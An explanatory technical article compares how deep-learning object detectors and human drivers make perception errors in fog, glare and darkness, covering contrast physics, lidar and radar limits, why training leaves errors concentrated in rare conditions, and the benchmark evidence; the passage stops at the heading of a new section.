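# Errors of deep-learning perception and of human perception in poor visibility

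## Perception errors, and what fog, glare and darkness do to the signal

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns sensor data into a description of which objects are in the scene, where they are, and how they move. In a modern car, its core is usually a deep neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that an algorithm has adjusted using example images. These networks and human drivers both make mistakes, and both do worse in fog, glare and darkness. The comparison matters because networks already assist drivers' perception in ordinary cars and replace it in robotaxis. Commercial robotaxis run in several American and Chinese cities, mostly warm ones with clear weather (Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026, *Fog-FWL*).

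Suppose that on a foggy morning a car is 50 metres from a pedestrian in a dark coat at the edge of a country road. The fog hides large dark objects beyond about 100 metres. The driver sees an upright smudge, slightly darker than the grey around it, and either recognises a person or doesn't. A camera behind the windscreen records the same smudge and passes the image to a network, which outputs either a box labelled "pedestrian" or nothing. If the driver or the network fails to detect the pedestrian, the error is a miss, or false negative. If either detects a pedestrian where there is only a signpost, the error is a false alarm, or false positive.

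Driver and camera start from nearly the same light. What they do with it differs a great deal.

### From pixels to boxes

A camera image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so a 1280 by 960 frame holds about 3.7 million numbers. The network's first layer slides small filters across this grid. Each filter multiplies the values in a small patch by its own weights and adds up the products, so its output is large where the patch contains a particular pattern, such as a vertical edge between a dark area and a bright one. The next layer does the same to the first layer's outputs, and many layers later the filters respond to larger arrangements such as legs, wheels or the outline of a coat. An algorithm sets the weights during training. It compares the network's output with the correct boxes for each example image, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that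 shrinks the difference, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The last layers produce candidates at thousands of positions in the image. Each candidate has four numbers that define a box, plus a score for each class of object. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, do this in a single pass. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first pick out regions that probably contain an object and then classify each region. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, tested one detector of each type on simulated fog because both designs are common. Several candidates usually cover the same pedestrian, so many detectors add a step that keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily. The detector then outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. This score looks like a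 probability, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that boxes scored 0.8, for example, are correct 80% of the time.

The system then compares each score with a threshold. Suppose the smudge at the roadside scores 0.35 as a pedestrian and a leaning signpost scores 0.32. With the threshold at 0.5, the system discards both and misses the pedestrian. At 0.3, it keeps both, so it detects the pedestrian but raises a false alarm about the signpost. A threshold of 0.33 would get this frame right, but only by luck, because the scores will be different in the next one. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for signposts risks being hit from behind. Drivers face the same trade-off when they decide whether to brake for a shadow.

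Researchers usually report misses and false alarms as recall and precision. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, so misses lower it. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, so false alarms lower it. Moving the threshold normally raises one and lowers the other. When both fall, the detector has become worse at telling objects from background.

### Error rates and error patterns

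Recall and precision measure how often an observer errs. An error pattern is the set of scenes in which those errors occur. Two observers with the same recall and precision can err in entirely different scenes.

Miss rates alone don't show whether a driver and a network miss the same pedestrians. Suppose each looks at 100 photographs, each showing one pedestrian in fog, and misses ten, a miss rate of 10%. If they miss the same ten, perhaps the ten in dark coats in front of dark hedges, combining their detections finds no more pedestrians. If they have no misses in common, at least one of them notices every pedestrian. If their errors are independent, they will both miss one of the 100 pedestrians on average (0.1 × 0.1 × 100).

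This matters most when a human driver and a perception network share a car. Driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking when a collision is imminent, steers or brakes while a human driver must supervise. The driver can catch what the network misses, but only in scenes where the driver does not also fail. An automated driving system does the whole driving task within set conditions, with no human supervising from the driver's seat to notice a pedestrian the network missed. On the usual scale of automation from 0 to 5, the human monitors the road up to level 2 and the automation monitors it from level 3 (Schoettle, 2017, *Sensor Fusion*).

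### Fog

Fog is a suspension of water droplets, very roughly 1 to 40 micrometres across, and droplets scatter light. Some of the light that leaves the pedestrian's coat therefore never reaches the car. At the same time daylight from all around scatters off the droplets in between and into the line of sight, which lays a pale glow over the coat. The standard formula, Koschmieder's law, adds the two contributions:

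I = J·e^(−βd) + A·(1 − e^(−βd))

Here I is the brightness that reaches the eye or the pixel, J is the brightness the object would have in clear air, and A is the brightness of the fog seen looking towards the horizon. The distance d is in metres, and the attenuation coefficient β, per metre, is larger in thicker fog. The factor e^(−βd) is the share of the object's own light that reaches the eye or pixel. It falls from nearly 1 close up, where I is almost equal to J, to nearly 0 far away, where the object disappears into a blank grey of brightness A.

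Detection depends on the difference between the object and what lies behind it. WMO, the World Meteorological Organization, defines luminance contrast as the difference between the luminance of an object and that of its background, divided by that of the background. For a pedestrian against open fog the background luminance is A, so the contrast in clear air is C0 = (J − A)/A. Subtracting A from both sides of Koschmieder's law gives I − A = (J − A)·e^(−βd), and dividing by A gives

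C = C0·e^(−βd)

Contrast decays exponentially with distance, as e^(−βd). The meteorological optical range is the distance at which 5% of it is left, which works out to 2.996/β, or about 3/β. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) used this relation to add graded fog to clear street photographs. Meteorologists call it fog when the range is below a kilometre, which corresponds to a β of about 0.003 per metre or more. The 5% threshold comes from human vision. Scripps Institution of Oceanography (1979) found that the visibility weather observers report by day fits a contrast threshold of 0.05. A camera won't necessarily fail at the same threshold, since a very low-noise sensor might register less contrast and a cheap one might need more.

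The optical range in the roadside scene is 100 metres, so β = 0.03 per metre. The pedestrian keeps 47% of their clear-air contrast at 25 metres (e^(−0.75)), 22% at 50 metres (e^(−1.5)) and 5% at 100 metres (e^(−3)).

Those numbers overstate the pedestrian's visibility if something dark stands right behind them. If the coat is a tenth as bright as the fog and the hedge behind it a fifth as bright, the contrast between them in clear air is 50%. At 50 metres, the difference in brightness shrinks to 22% of its original size, as before, but the fog's glow also raises the hedge from 0.20 to 0.82 of the fog's brightness. This reduces the contrast to 2.7%, about a twentieth of the original. The pedestrian is therefore already below the 5% threshold at half the optical range, in fog that a weather station would describe as 100-metre visibility.

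The formula also shows how fog weakens the output of the network's edge filters. An edge filter subtracts one side of an image patch from the other, so a glow that covers both sides equally cancels out, but the output shrinks in proportion to the difference between the sides. At 50 metres, the filter that outlines the coat outputs 22% of its clear-air value. Later layers compare such outputs with offsets learned in training, and if the training images showed clear weather, the network can treat a 22% response as background texture.

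*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) provides a fairly clean test of how much of the loss in fog comes from the light and how much from the network. Panwar and colleagues rendered the same simulated streets in clear air and in three densities of fog, with optical ranges of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. A detector trained on the clear images found 62% of the annotated vehicles in clear air, 44% in the 100-metre fog of the worked example (β = 0.03) and 25% in the 50-metre fog. Precision also fell, from 0.81 in clear air to 0.69 in the densest fog, so a badly placed threshold does not explain the change. When they trained a separate detector of the same type on each fog density, recall rose to 67% at 100 metres and 59% at 50 metres. At 100 metres, therefore, the light still carried enough information to find the vehicles, but the detector trained on clear images failed to use it. They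 explain the slight improvement over clear air by noting that fog also hides background clutter and that they annotated no vehicle beyond 100 metres.

These results are good evidence of how networks perform, but much weaker evidence of what happens on real roads. The fog was simulated, and the only objects were cars, vans and trucks, which are wider than pedestrians and cover more pixels. The results are also error rates, so they don't show whether a person would have missed the same vehicles.

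A simple way to clean an image before detection is to invert Koschmieder's law by subtracting the glow and then dividing by e^(−βd). But the division also multiplies every error in the pixel values, by 4.5 at 50 metres and by 20 at 100 metres. Panwar and colleagues tried three defogging methods. In the densest fog, the best of them raised the recall of the detector trained on clear images from 25% to 44%, while training on fog achieved 59%. The method that restored images most faithfully, a neural network they had tuned on the same simulated fog, helped detection no more than a simple contrast-boosting method from 2009.

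Real fog is also patchier than a single β allows. A bank of fog can sit directly in front of the pedestrian while the rest of the road is fairly clear. Fog reduces contrast more at greater distances, whereas a misted windscreen reduces it equally at all distances. Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012), in *Foggy perception slows us down*, found that because of this difference, the two distort drivers' sense of speed in opposite directions.

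### Glare

Glare leaves the pedestrian's light alone and adds other light on top of it. When an oncoming headlamp shines into an eye, the tissues of the eye scatter some of the beam across the retina. The driver experiences a luminous veil over the whole scene, densest near the lamp. Electropedia's *veiling luminance* (2020) gives the standard term for it, and disability glare is the loss of visible contrast that results. A simple formula estimates the veil:

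L = 10·E/θ²

L is the veiling luminance in candelas per square metre, E is the illuminance in lux that the lamp produces at the eye, and θ is the angle in degrees between the lamp and the line of sight. *On the cause of disability glare and its dependence on glare angle* gives the formula's valid range as 1 to 30 degrees and notes that individuals vary widely. It also includes an age correction, which doubles the veiling luminance for a 70-year-old.

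The veil adds the same luminance to the pedestrian and the background, so the difference between them stays the same while the background grows brighter. If the background has luminance B and the veil has luminance L, the contrast falls to B/(B + L) of its former value. Ungewiss, Schiefer and colleagues (2022), in *Does intraocular straylight predict night driving visual performance?*, built a night-driving simulator to match real low-beam headlamps. The simulated oncoming car produced between 0.04 and 1.35 lux at the driver's eye, and the road surface ahead had a luminance of roughly 0.6 to 2 candelas per square metre.

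If a lamp 3 degrees off the line of sight contributes 1 lux and the background is 1 candela per square metre, the veil is 10/9, or 1.1, candelas per square metre, and 47% of the contrast remains. The contrast of a man in black clothing, which was 29% in the simulator, drops to about 14%. For a 70-year-old driver, the veil doubles and the man's contrast drops to 9%. Angle matters most here because the formula squares it, so moving the lamp out to 6 degrees raises the remaining contrast from 47% to 78%.

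Simulator measurements support part of this. The 15 participants were healthy adults aged 54 to 81. With glare, the median contrast they needed to read a test symbol rose by a factor of about 1.7 when the simulated car stood still and about 2.5 when it moved. The effect on recognising hazards was less clear. Median recognition distance fell by 9 metres for a wild boar and by 18.5 metres for a man in grey, but rose by 8 metres for a man in black. None of these changes was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 15 people. The runs without glare also always came first, so practice may have hidden some of the harm. A direct measurement of how much light each eye scattered predicted recognition distance poorly, while contrast sensitivity under glare predicted it well for the boar (r = 0.93). The formula seems to predict how much an average eye loses to glare, but not how well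 a given driver will cope.

Glare affects cameras as well as eyes, partly by saturating their pixels. A pixel accumulates charge in proportion to the light that falls on it until it is full, and then outputs its maximum value however much more light arrives. If a pedestrian's image falls inside the saturated area around a headlamp or a low sun, the difference between the pedestrian's coat and the background is not recorded, and no later processing can restore it. A shorter exposure keeps the lamp within the pixels' range but collects less light from everything else, so many automotive cameras combine a long and a short exposure.

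The other problem is lens flare, in which light reflects between the glass surfaces of the lens and reaches the sensor as a general haze and scattered bright spots. The haze reduces contrast by the same arithmetic as the veil in the eye. The spots have edges and shapes, so a detector can in principle misclassify them as objects. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) groups lens flare with fog as a disturbance that changes pixel brightness but not the geometry of the scene. The strength of the flare depends on the lens coatings and the dirt on the windscreen, so no equivalent of 10E/θ² holds for every camera.

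### Darkness

Light arrives in discrete photons, at random moments. If a pixel collects N photons per exposure on average, the count in a single exposure typically varies by √N. This variation is 100 photons, or 1%, when the average is 10,000, and 10 photons, or 10%, when the average is 100. This photon noise is a property of light, so improving the sensor does not remove it.

A pedestrian with contrast C changes the count by C·N. Dividing that change by the noise, √N, gives a ratio of C·√N. Fog and glare reduce C and darkness reduces N, so the ratio covers all three. Suppose the dark coat has a clear-air contrast of 80%, which fog reduces to 18% at 50 metres. By day, with 10,000 photons per pixel, the ratio is 18 and the coat stands out. At dusk, with 100 photons per pixel, the ratio is 1.8 and a single pixel of the coat is hard to distinguish from noise.

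Cameras and human eyes both compensate for low light by pooling the signal. Adding up 100 neighbouring pixels raises the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold, but it merges them into one coarse dot, which makes a distant person harder to recognise. A longer exposure also gathers more photons, but it blurs anything that moves. The retina makes similar compromises in dim light by summing over larger areas and longer times, which is part of the reason contrast sensitivity drops so steeply at night.

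In most night driving, the practical limit on how far a driver can see is the reach of the headlamps. Schoettle estimates that a driver can realistically see a pedestrian at 1,000 metres or more by day, but at about 75 metres under typical American low beams. At 100 km/h, a car covers 75 metres in 2.7 seconds. A visible-light camera relies on the same headlamps.

Fog weakens the signal more at night than by day because light must travel from the headlamp to the pedestrian and back. It passes through the fog twice, so e^(−βd) becomes e^(−2βd). With β = 0.03, a pedestrian at 50 metres returns 5% of the light they would return in clear air, compared with the 22% that survives a single crossing by day. Droplets close to the car also scatter the beam straight back, which the driver sees as a white wall.

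### Lidar and radar

Lidar has this problem by design. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes, which gives the distance to each point it hits. It brings its own light, so darkness does not trouble it. But in fog its echo from distance d fades by e^(−2βd), on top of the ordinary weakening with distance. Most car lidars use near-infrared light at 905 or 1550 nanometres. Earlier laboratory work that Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, cite found that attenuation hardly depends on wavelength in this part of the spectrum once visibility is below 500 metres, so the β for visible light is a fair guide. In the fog of the roadside scene:

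| Distance | Daylight contrast left, e^(−βd) | Lidar echo left, e^(−2βd) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 55% |
| 25 m | 47% | 22% |
| 50 m | 22% | 5% |
| 75 m | 11% | 1.1% |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.25% |

Bijelic and colleagues tested four lidar models, now old, in a French fog chamber. When visibility was under 40 metres, none of them detected a highly reflective target much beyond 20 metres. By the formula, an echo from 25 metres, farther than any of them reached, has about 2% of its clear-air strength in 40-metre visibility. In the simulated 50-metre fog of Panwar and colleagues, lidar returns almost disappeared beyond 36 metres, where the same calculation gives a little over 1%. The chamber and simulator results therefore roughly agree on how weak an echo can get before the lidar loses it. The chamber figures are, if anything, generous, because the targets were wet and shiny and faced the sensor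 squarely.

Fog droplets weaken the echoes from objects and also produce echoes of their own. In the chamber, these formed a cloud of spurious points around the sensor. Most lidars keep only the two or three strongest echoes of each pulse, and a nearby fog bank can return a stronger echo than the car behind it. Ikeda and colleagues measured how often this removes the car's echo from the data. They parked one to three vehicles 10 to 20 metres from a lidar, blew machine-made fog in between, and recorded the complete returning signal before the sensor's usual selection. In their hardest condition, where the echoes from the vehicles had less than 40% of their clear-air strength on average, the vehicle's echo was among the three strongest for only 34.9% of the pulses aimed at it. In the moderate condition, it was 65.8%. A better network could not have helped with the remaining pulses, because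 an ordinary lidar would have discarded the vehicle's echo before any network received the data.

A network that processes such data can miss real objects or detect ones that do not exist. In *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024), a lidar detector detected fewer distant objects as simulated fog thickened, and in the densest fog it also reported nonexistent vehicles and pedestrians close to the car.

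Fog has little effect on automotive radar. At 77 gigahertz, radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, a hundred times the diameter of even a large fog droplet, so the droplets scatter it very little. The formula in the International Telecommunication Union's recommendation *Attenuation due to clouds and fog* (2023) gives a loss of 1.6 decibels per kilometre in thick fog at 10 °C, with visibility of about 50 metres. In that fog, a radar pulse travelling to an object 100 metres away and back keeps 93% of its power, while a lidar pulse keeps about six millionths.

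Radar's long wavelength limits the detail it can capture. Schoettle lists angular resolutions of about 0.02 degrees for the human eye, 0.1 degrees for lidar and 0.5 to 5 degrees for radar. At 50 metres those angles span about 2 centimetres, 9 centimetres, and anything from 44 centimetres to more than 4 metres. A radar may therefore detect something at the roadside, and measure how fast it is approaching, without separating a pedestrian from a nearby signpost. Newer radars also resolve height, but Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, still describe their returns as sparse and uneven. Reflections that reach the sensor via other surfaces create false detections, and targets that reflect weakly are missed. Standard radar processing, like lidar's, deletes echoes below a cut-off before the network receives them. Wu and colleagues call radar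 more resilient than cameras or lidar in bad weather, though not immune to it. Many designs combine the sensors because their weaknesses differ.

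## Why training leaves errors concentrated in rare conditions

In Panwar and colleagues' simulated fog, a detector trained on clear images missed many vehicles that a detector of the same type found after training on fog. The images therefore held enough information to detect those vehicles, and the difference came from training. Much of that difference follows from what training optimises.

Write f_w(x) for the output of a network with weights w on image x, and y for the correct boxes. A loss function ℓ turns the mismatch between the two into one number, which is near zero when the output is good. Training searches for weights that make the average loss over n example images as small as possible:

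L(w) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i)

Each image carries the same weight, 1/n, whether it shows a sunny junction or a pedestrian in fog.

People have already drawn the correct boxes on those n images, so the detector is needed only for new ones. The hope is that a low average on the n images means a low average on the road, and probability theory supports this under certain assumptions. If a finished network is tested on n pedestrians who were not in its training images, then by Hoeffding's inequality the measured miss rate will lie within √(ln 40 / (2n)) of the true one with at least 95% probability. For 10,000 pedestrians, that margin is 1.4 percentage points.

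The inequality requires the test pedestrians to be independent draws from the same distribution as the pedestrians the car will meet. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames from ten drives amount to far fewer independent examples. If the test images come from sunny Californian streets and the car drives through a foggy Italian winter, the bound no longer applies. A difference between the data a network trained on and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, call the assumption that no such shift occurs "usual (yet often unrealistic)".

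### Average and conditional miss rates

Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the average. Sort the frames by condition, such as clear day, fog or night. Let πk be the share of frames in condition k and Rk the miss rate in that condition. The overall miss rate is then

R = Σ πk·Rk

Suppose every frame contains one pedestrian and 0.5% of frames are foggy. The detector misses 20% of pedestrians in fog and 0.5% otherwise. The overall rate is 0.005 × 0.20 + 0.995 × 0.005, or about 0.6%. That looks excellent, although the detector misses one pedestrian in five in fog. Now compare two possible improvements:

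| Detector | Misses outside fog | Misses in fog | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5% | 20% | 0.598% |
| A fifth fewer misses outside fog | 0.4% | 20% | 0.498% |
| No misses in fog | 0.5% | 0% | 0.498% |

An improvement in clear weather and an improvement in fog can each lower the average error by a tenth of a percentage point. An engineer who picks the network with the best average score then has no reason to prefer the one that works better in fog. The clear-weather improvement is probably also easier to achieve, since clear-weather images are much easier to collect.

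In a valley where 20% of frames are foggy, the original detector's overall miss rate would be 4.4%, about seven times higher, with the same network. Fog can also count for less in an average over pedestrians than its share of frames would suggest, because fewer people and vehicles are out in it, as Mohamed and Huang point out.

The same weighting applies during training. The algorithm usually adjusts the network's weights after each small batch of images, and a random batch of 64 frames from this example has a 73% chance of containing no fog. But a foggy frame with a badly wrong output has a large loss, so it tends to shift the weights more than an easy clear frame does. A large network may also have enough capacity to handle both conditions well.

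Scarcity is harder to fix. A collection of 10,000 such frames includes about 50 foggy ones, which can't cover many combinations of clothing, posture, distance and background. Fifty are also too few to measure the miss rate precisely. If the detector misses 10 of those 50 pedestrians, the true miss rate in fog could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. Combinations of rare conditions are rarer still. If a quarter of frames come from night drives and one pedestrian in fifty is pushing a bicycle, about 25 frames in a million show someone pushing a bicycle in fog at night, assuming that the three are independent. Real collections are just as unbalanced. Mohamed and Huang had 270,000 clear-weather training images but only 1,140 images of real fog.

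### Shortcuts

Scarcity matters more because the loss doesn't require networks to rely only on features that pedestrians keep in every setting. Using any pattern that accompanies the label in the training images lowers the loss, so the algorithm strengthens the network's response to it. If most pedestrians in those images stand on pavements in front of shopfronts, then paving and shopfronts help to predict the label. If most cars have a characteristic sheen, a small patch of sheen may be enough to predict "car". Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on texture, background or context that happened to predict the label in training. A test set from the same source contains the same coincidences, so a good score on it doesn't rule out shortcuts.

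Texture is the best-known case. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed two of the new image distortions in *LAION-C* to destroy the texture cues that many models rely on. Geirhos and colleagues mention that training networks to rely more on shape makes them more robust to many distortions.

Fog removes these cues unequally. By Koschmieder's law, it shrinks all brightness differences at a given distance by the same factor, so the small ones fall below the noise first. In the roadside scene, the outline of the dark coat still has a contrast of 18% at 50 metres, so it stays visible. If the folds and seams of the cloth differ by 5% of the fog's brightness in clear air, they differ by only 1.1% at 50 metres. That is roughly the photon noise of a pixel that collects 10,000 photons, so most of the texture is lost.

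Fog reduces the contrast of the background more than that of a pedestrian because the background is farther away. A pedestrian at 25 metres keeps 47% of their clear-air contrast, but a row of houses at 100 metres keeps only 5%. Darkness also hides the background when headlamps light a person but not the surroundings. Two networks with identical scores in clear weather can therefore differ a good deal in fog, depending on how much each relies on a person's outline rather than on clothing and background.

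Some early examples of misclassification in fog may have come from a classifier using the background as a shortcut. In *On the Susceptibility of Deep Neural Networks to Natural Perturbations*, Ozdag, Raj and colleagues added synthetic fog to street photographs and ran the Inception image classifier on them. Photographs that it had labelled as cars, bikes or traffic lights were now labelled "fountain", "scuba diver", "submarine" or "aircraft carrier". People tend to photograph all of these against pale water or haze, which fits the shortcut explanation. The evidence is weak, since "parking meter", which doesn't fit, also came up often. Ozdag and colleagues also searched through fog settings until the label changed, so their examples don't give an error rate.

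### Training on distorted images

If fog is missing from the training images, the obvious remedy is to add it. Geirhos and colleagues tested this kind of remedy in 2018 on simpler distortions. They sorted photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair, so guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. They then trained copies of one network design, ResNet-50, from scratch, each on a single type of image, such as ordinary colour, greyscale, low contrast, blur or noise. For comparison, people in a laboratory classified distorted photographs after seeing each one for 200 milliseconds.

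Each specialised network beat the human observers by a large margin on its own distortion. On the others it did slightly better than an ordinary network in a few cases and worse in some. The most striking failure involved two kinds of noise that look much alike to a person. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on either kind performed close to chance on the other. (Geirhos and colleagues had no formal human data for salt-and-pepper noise, so the human side of this comparison rests on informal viewing.)

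Networks trained on eight types of image at once reached high accuracy on all eight. But when Geirhos and colleagues left one kind of noise out of the training mixture, accuracy on that noise was only 11 to 14%, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it. They concluded that training on distorted images cannot fully solve the problem, because the number of possible distortions is unlimited.

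Training sets have since grown from about a million images to hundreds of millions or billions. According to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human robustness across 17 sets of altered images, and two of them surpassed it overall. But none came near human performance on blurred images. This matters for cars because a wet or misted windscreen blurs the image.

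Some of the progress comes from familiarity with the test's distortions. Li and colleagues searched LAION, a huge collection of images scraped from the web, for the corruptions in a popular robustness test, and easily found noise, blur and bad weather. LAION's images already include such distortions, so a high score from a network trained on them no longer shows that it can handle new ones. On artificial distortions chosen to be rare even on the web, most models scored much lower, though the best still matched or beat the best human observers. Web-scale training has added many conditions that were previously absent, which is a real gain, but they are still rare and so carry little weight in an average.

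### Camera detectors in real fog and at night

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American driving dataset. They then tested them on fog, rain, snow and night images from ACDC, a Swiss dataset. Night driving is common, but they deliberately excluded it from training along with the bad weather, so all four conditions had zero weight in the training loss.

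They scored the detectors by mAP50. To calculate it, one sweeps the confidence threshold from high to low for each class of object, plots precision against recall and takes the area under the curve. A box counts as correct if its area of overlap with the true box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. The mean over the classes is the mAP50, and a perfect detector scores 1. These are the results for YOLO11m, which had the highest score in clear weather:

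| Condition | People in test images | mAP50, all classes | mAP50, cars | mAP50, people | Recall, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 4,242 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 55% |
| Fog | 238 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 45% |
| Snow | 778 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 47% |
| Rain | 1,826 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 42% |
| Night | 829 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 36% |

In fog, each of the five detectors lost between 9% and 13% of its score for people, but none lost more than 3% of its overall (all-classes) score. The overall score gives equal weight to cars, buses, trucks and people, so a rise in the score for buses helped offset the loss for people, even though the fog images contain only 23 buses.

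Nearly all the additional errors with people in fog and at night are misses. YOLO11m detected far fewer people in those conditions, but its detections were about as likely to be correct as in clear weather. Its precision for people was 0.75 in clear weather, 0.72 in fog and 0.74 at night.

At night, the five detectors lost 50% to 63% of their overall mAP50. This probably overstates the decline, again because the average weights all classes equally. The night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, and the scores for these two classes fell by 73% to 91%. Averaged over only cars and people, YOLO11m's score falls by 27% instead of 54%, which is still a serious loss. For people alone, it falls by 35%.

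Mahin and colleagues attribute the collapse in bus detection to poor light and contrast, but that can't be the whole explanation, since a bus is larger than a car and should be easier to detect. Rarity in training may matter more. The training images contain 139,549 cars, 16,784 people, 7,424 trucks and 2,732 buses, and the losses at night are generally larger for the rarer classes. Swiss buses may also look different from American ones. The same uncertainty affects all the results, because the clear images and the bad-weather images come from different countries and cameras, so the losses may not be due to weather alone. ACDC also does not record visibility, and light fog could explain why the detectors performed so well in the fog images.

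Indoor tests avoid some of these problems by making fog and measuring it. Mehra, Riffard and colleagues (2025), in *Would SWIR modality help for detection and segmentation in harsh weather conditions?*, filmed one person and one car in a French test chamber while fog thickened and then cleared, with visibility varying between roughly 10 and 1,000 metres. They ran YOLOv8, trained on ordinary photographs, on images from a normal colour camera. It detected the person and the car in every frame in clear air and in artificial rain. In the fog sequence, it made 103 of 174 possible detections, a recall of 59%, with three false alarms. The 59% depends on how long the fog stayed thick, and the whole test uses a single static scene, so the figure doesn't apply to real roads. Mahin and colleagues also found many misses and few false alarms.

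A German indoor test was more encouraging at close range. In *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, Fadl, Schön and colleagues placed a pedestrian dummy up to 50 metres away in fog with a visibility of about 10, 30 or 100 metres. With the dummy 10 metres away in the densest fog, YOLO11 detected it with a confidence of 0.83, and another detector, DETR, with 0.98. Fog that dense leaves only about 5% of the dummy's clear-air contrast at that distance, which is the human threshold used to define optical range. A person 10 metres away fills many pixels, and pooling them can make up for a faint signal. But a car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds. The paper reports only confidence scores, not how often the detectors missed the dummy.

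None of these tests treats glare as a separate condition. ACDC has no glare category, and Fadl and colleagues list headlight reflections among the topics still to be studied. The tests therefore measure losses in fog and at night but not the losses caused by a low sun or oncoming headlights.

Coarse categories such as "fog" and "clear" also hide how quickly a detector fails as fog thickens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) describes a test in which synthetic fog thickened step by step in images of drones. About a third of the total loss in score came with the lightest fog, and roughly 70% had occurred by the third level. As contrast fell, the confidence of detections dropped below the threshold and they were lost. The test used small drones against the sky rather than pedestrians on a road, but the same mechanism affects the smudge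 in the roadside scene. When a detection's confidence is just above the threshold in clear air, a small loss of contrast is enough to bring it below.

### Simulated fog

Simulation can add fog to any number of clear images, and the bounding boxes labeled on those images still apply. How much training on simulated fog helps depends heavily on where the test fog comes from. Panwar and colleagues used the same simulator for their training and test fog, and training on fog recovered almost all of the lost performance.

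Mohamed and Huang found that training networks on simulated fog improved their performance in simulated fog but not in real fog. They trained networks on 270,000 street images, either clear or with simulated fog, and tested them on their 1,140 images of real fog. The network trained on clear images had a mean average precision of 0.065, compared with 0.063 for training on fog of a single density and 0.059 for training on a mixture of densities. Training on images from an older fog simulator did no better than training on clear images from the same source. In simulated fog, the networks trained on fog scored about 0.32 and outperformed the one trained on clear images.

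This looks much like the 2018 result for the two kinds of noise, in which training on one distortion produced a network specialised in that distortion. Real fog differs from simulated fog in ways that people may barely notice. Errors in a pixel's estimated distance give it the wrong amount of fog, and the usual formula assumes that the fog is even and its glow has a single brightness. *SynFog* (2024) describes a comparison of simulated images with photographs from a small fog chamber lit by lamps. As the fog thickened, the colour channels in the photographs followed a trend that a fuller simulation of light and camera reproduced but the standard scattering model did not.

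Simulated fog that looks more realistic to people does not necessarily train a better detector. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of simulated images, and the viewers preferred the new simulator's fog to the older one's in 93% of 440 comparisons. But detectors pretrained on either kind of image and then trained on real fog performed about equally well. An odd tint bothers human viewers but may not affect the edges that a detector uses.

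The camera, the country and the style of labelling changed along with the fog, and these differences also contributed to the poor scores on real fog. The experiment therefore shows only that the benefit of simulated fog was too small to make up for all these differences. Simulated fog helped a little when Mohamed and Huang trained on it first and then on real fog. Training on real fog alone gave a score of 0.255 on real images held out from training. Adding the simulated stage lowered the score to between 0.236 and 0.249 at the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, but raised it to between 0.257 and 0.267 at ten times that rate. The gain was at most 0.012, and some of it may be due to the higher rate, because the training on real fog alone used the usual one.

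### Restored images and more real data

Restoring the image before detection avoids retraining the detector, but in tests by Panwar and colleagues it recovered at most about half of the detection performance lost to fog. The simple contrast-boosting method made the images less similar to the clear originals than the foggy images were, by a standard measure of structural similarity. It still improved detection, probably because it strengthens outlines even though it distorts colour and texture.

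*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) also reports a partial recovery for drones and suggests why it is only partial. Restoration can reduce misses by making the target more visible, but it can also alter object boundaries and image statistics. The restored image then differs from the detector's training images in a new way. Retraining the detector on restored images might help with that difference, but it would not recover detail that the fog has made too faint to distinguish from noise.

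The remaining options are to collect more real bad-weather images or to give more weight to those already in the training set. Changing the weight is easy. If foggy frames make up 0.5% of the data, showing each one 50 times as often raises their share of the training loss to about 20%. But the network still trains on the same few pedestrians in the same few streets. Geirhos and colleagues note that deep networks have enough capacity to memorise their training data completely, so the loss on those frames can fall to almost zero while new foggy scenes remain difficult. Collecting new images avoids this problem, but it depends on the weather, and someone has to draw boxes around objects that are hard to see.

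Training on fog can also worsen a network's performance in clear weather. In Mohamed and Huang's tests, networks trained only on clear images did better on clear images than those trained only on simulated fog. Among the fog-trained networks, those trained on several fog densities generally lost less performance. Training on a mixture of clear and foggy images would presumably reduce the loss further. Even a small loss in clear weather can cancel a large gain in fog in the average. In the worked example, a rise in clear-weather misses from 0.5% to 0.6% would offset the removal of every miss in fog. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the consequences of the misses, which the average doesn't measure.

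No training set can recover all of the lost performance. In Panwar and colleagues' tests in 50-metre fog, even the detector trained on that fog fell short of the clear-air score, because vehicles more than 50 metres away had faded too much for the camera to resolve.

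## Errors in unfamiliar places and with unfamiliar objects

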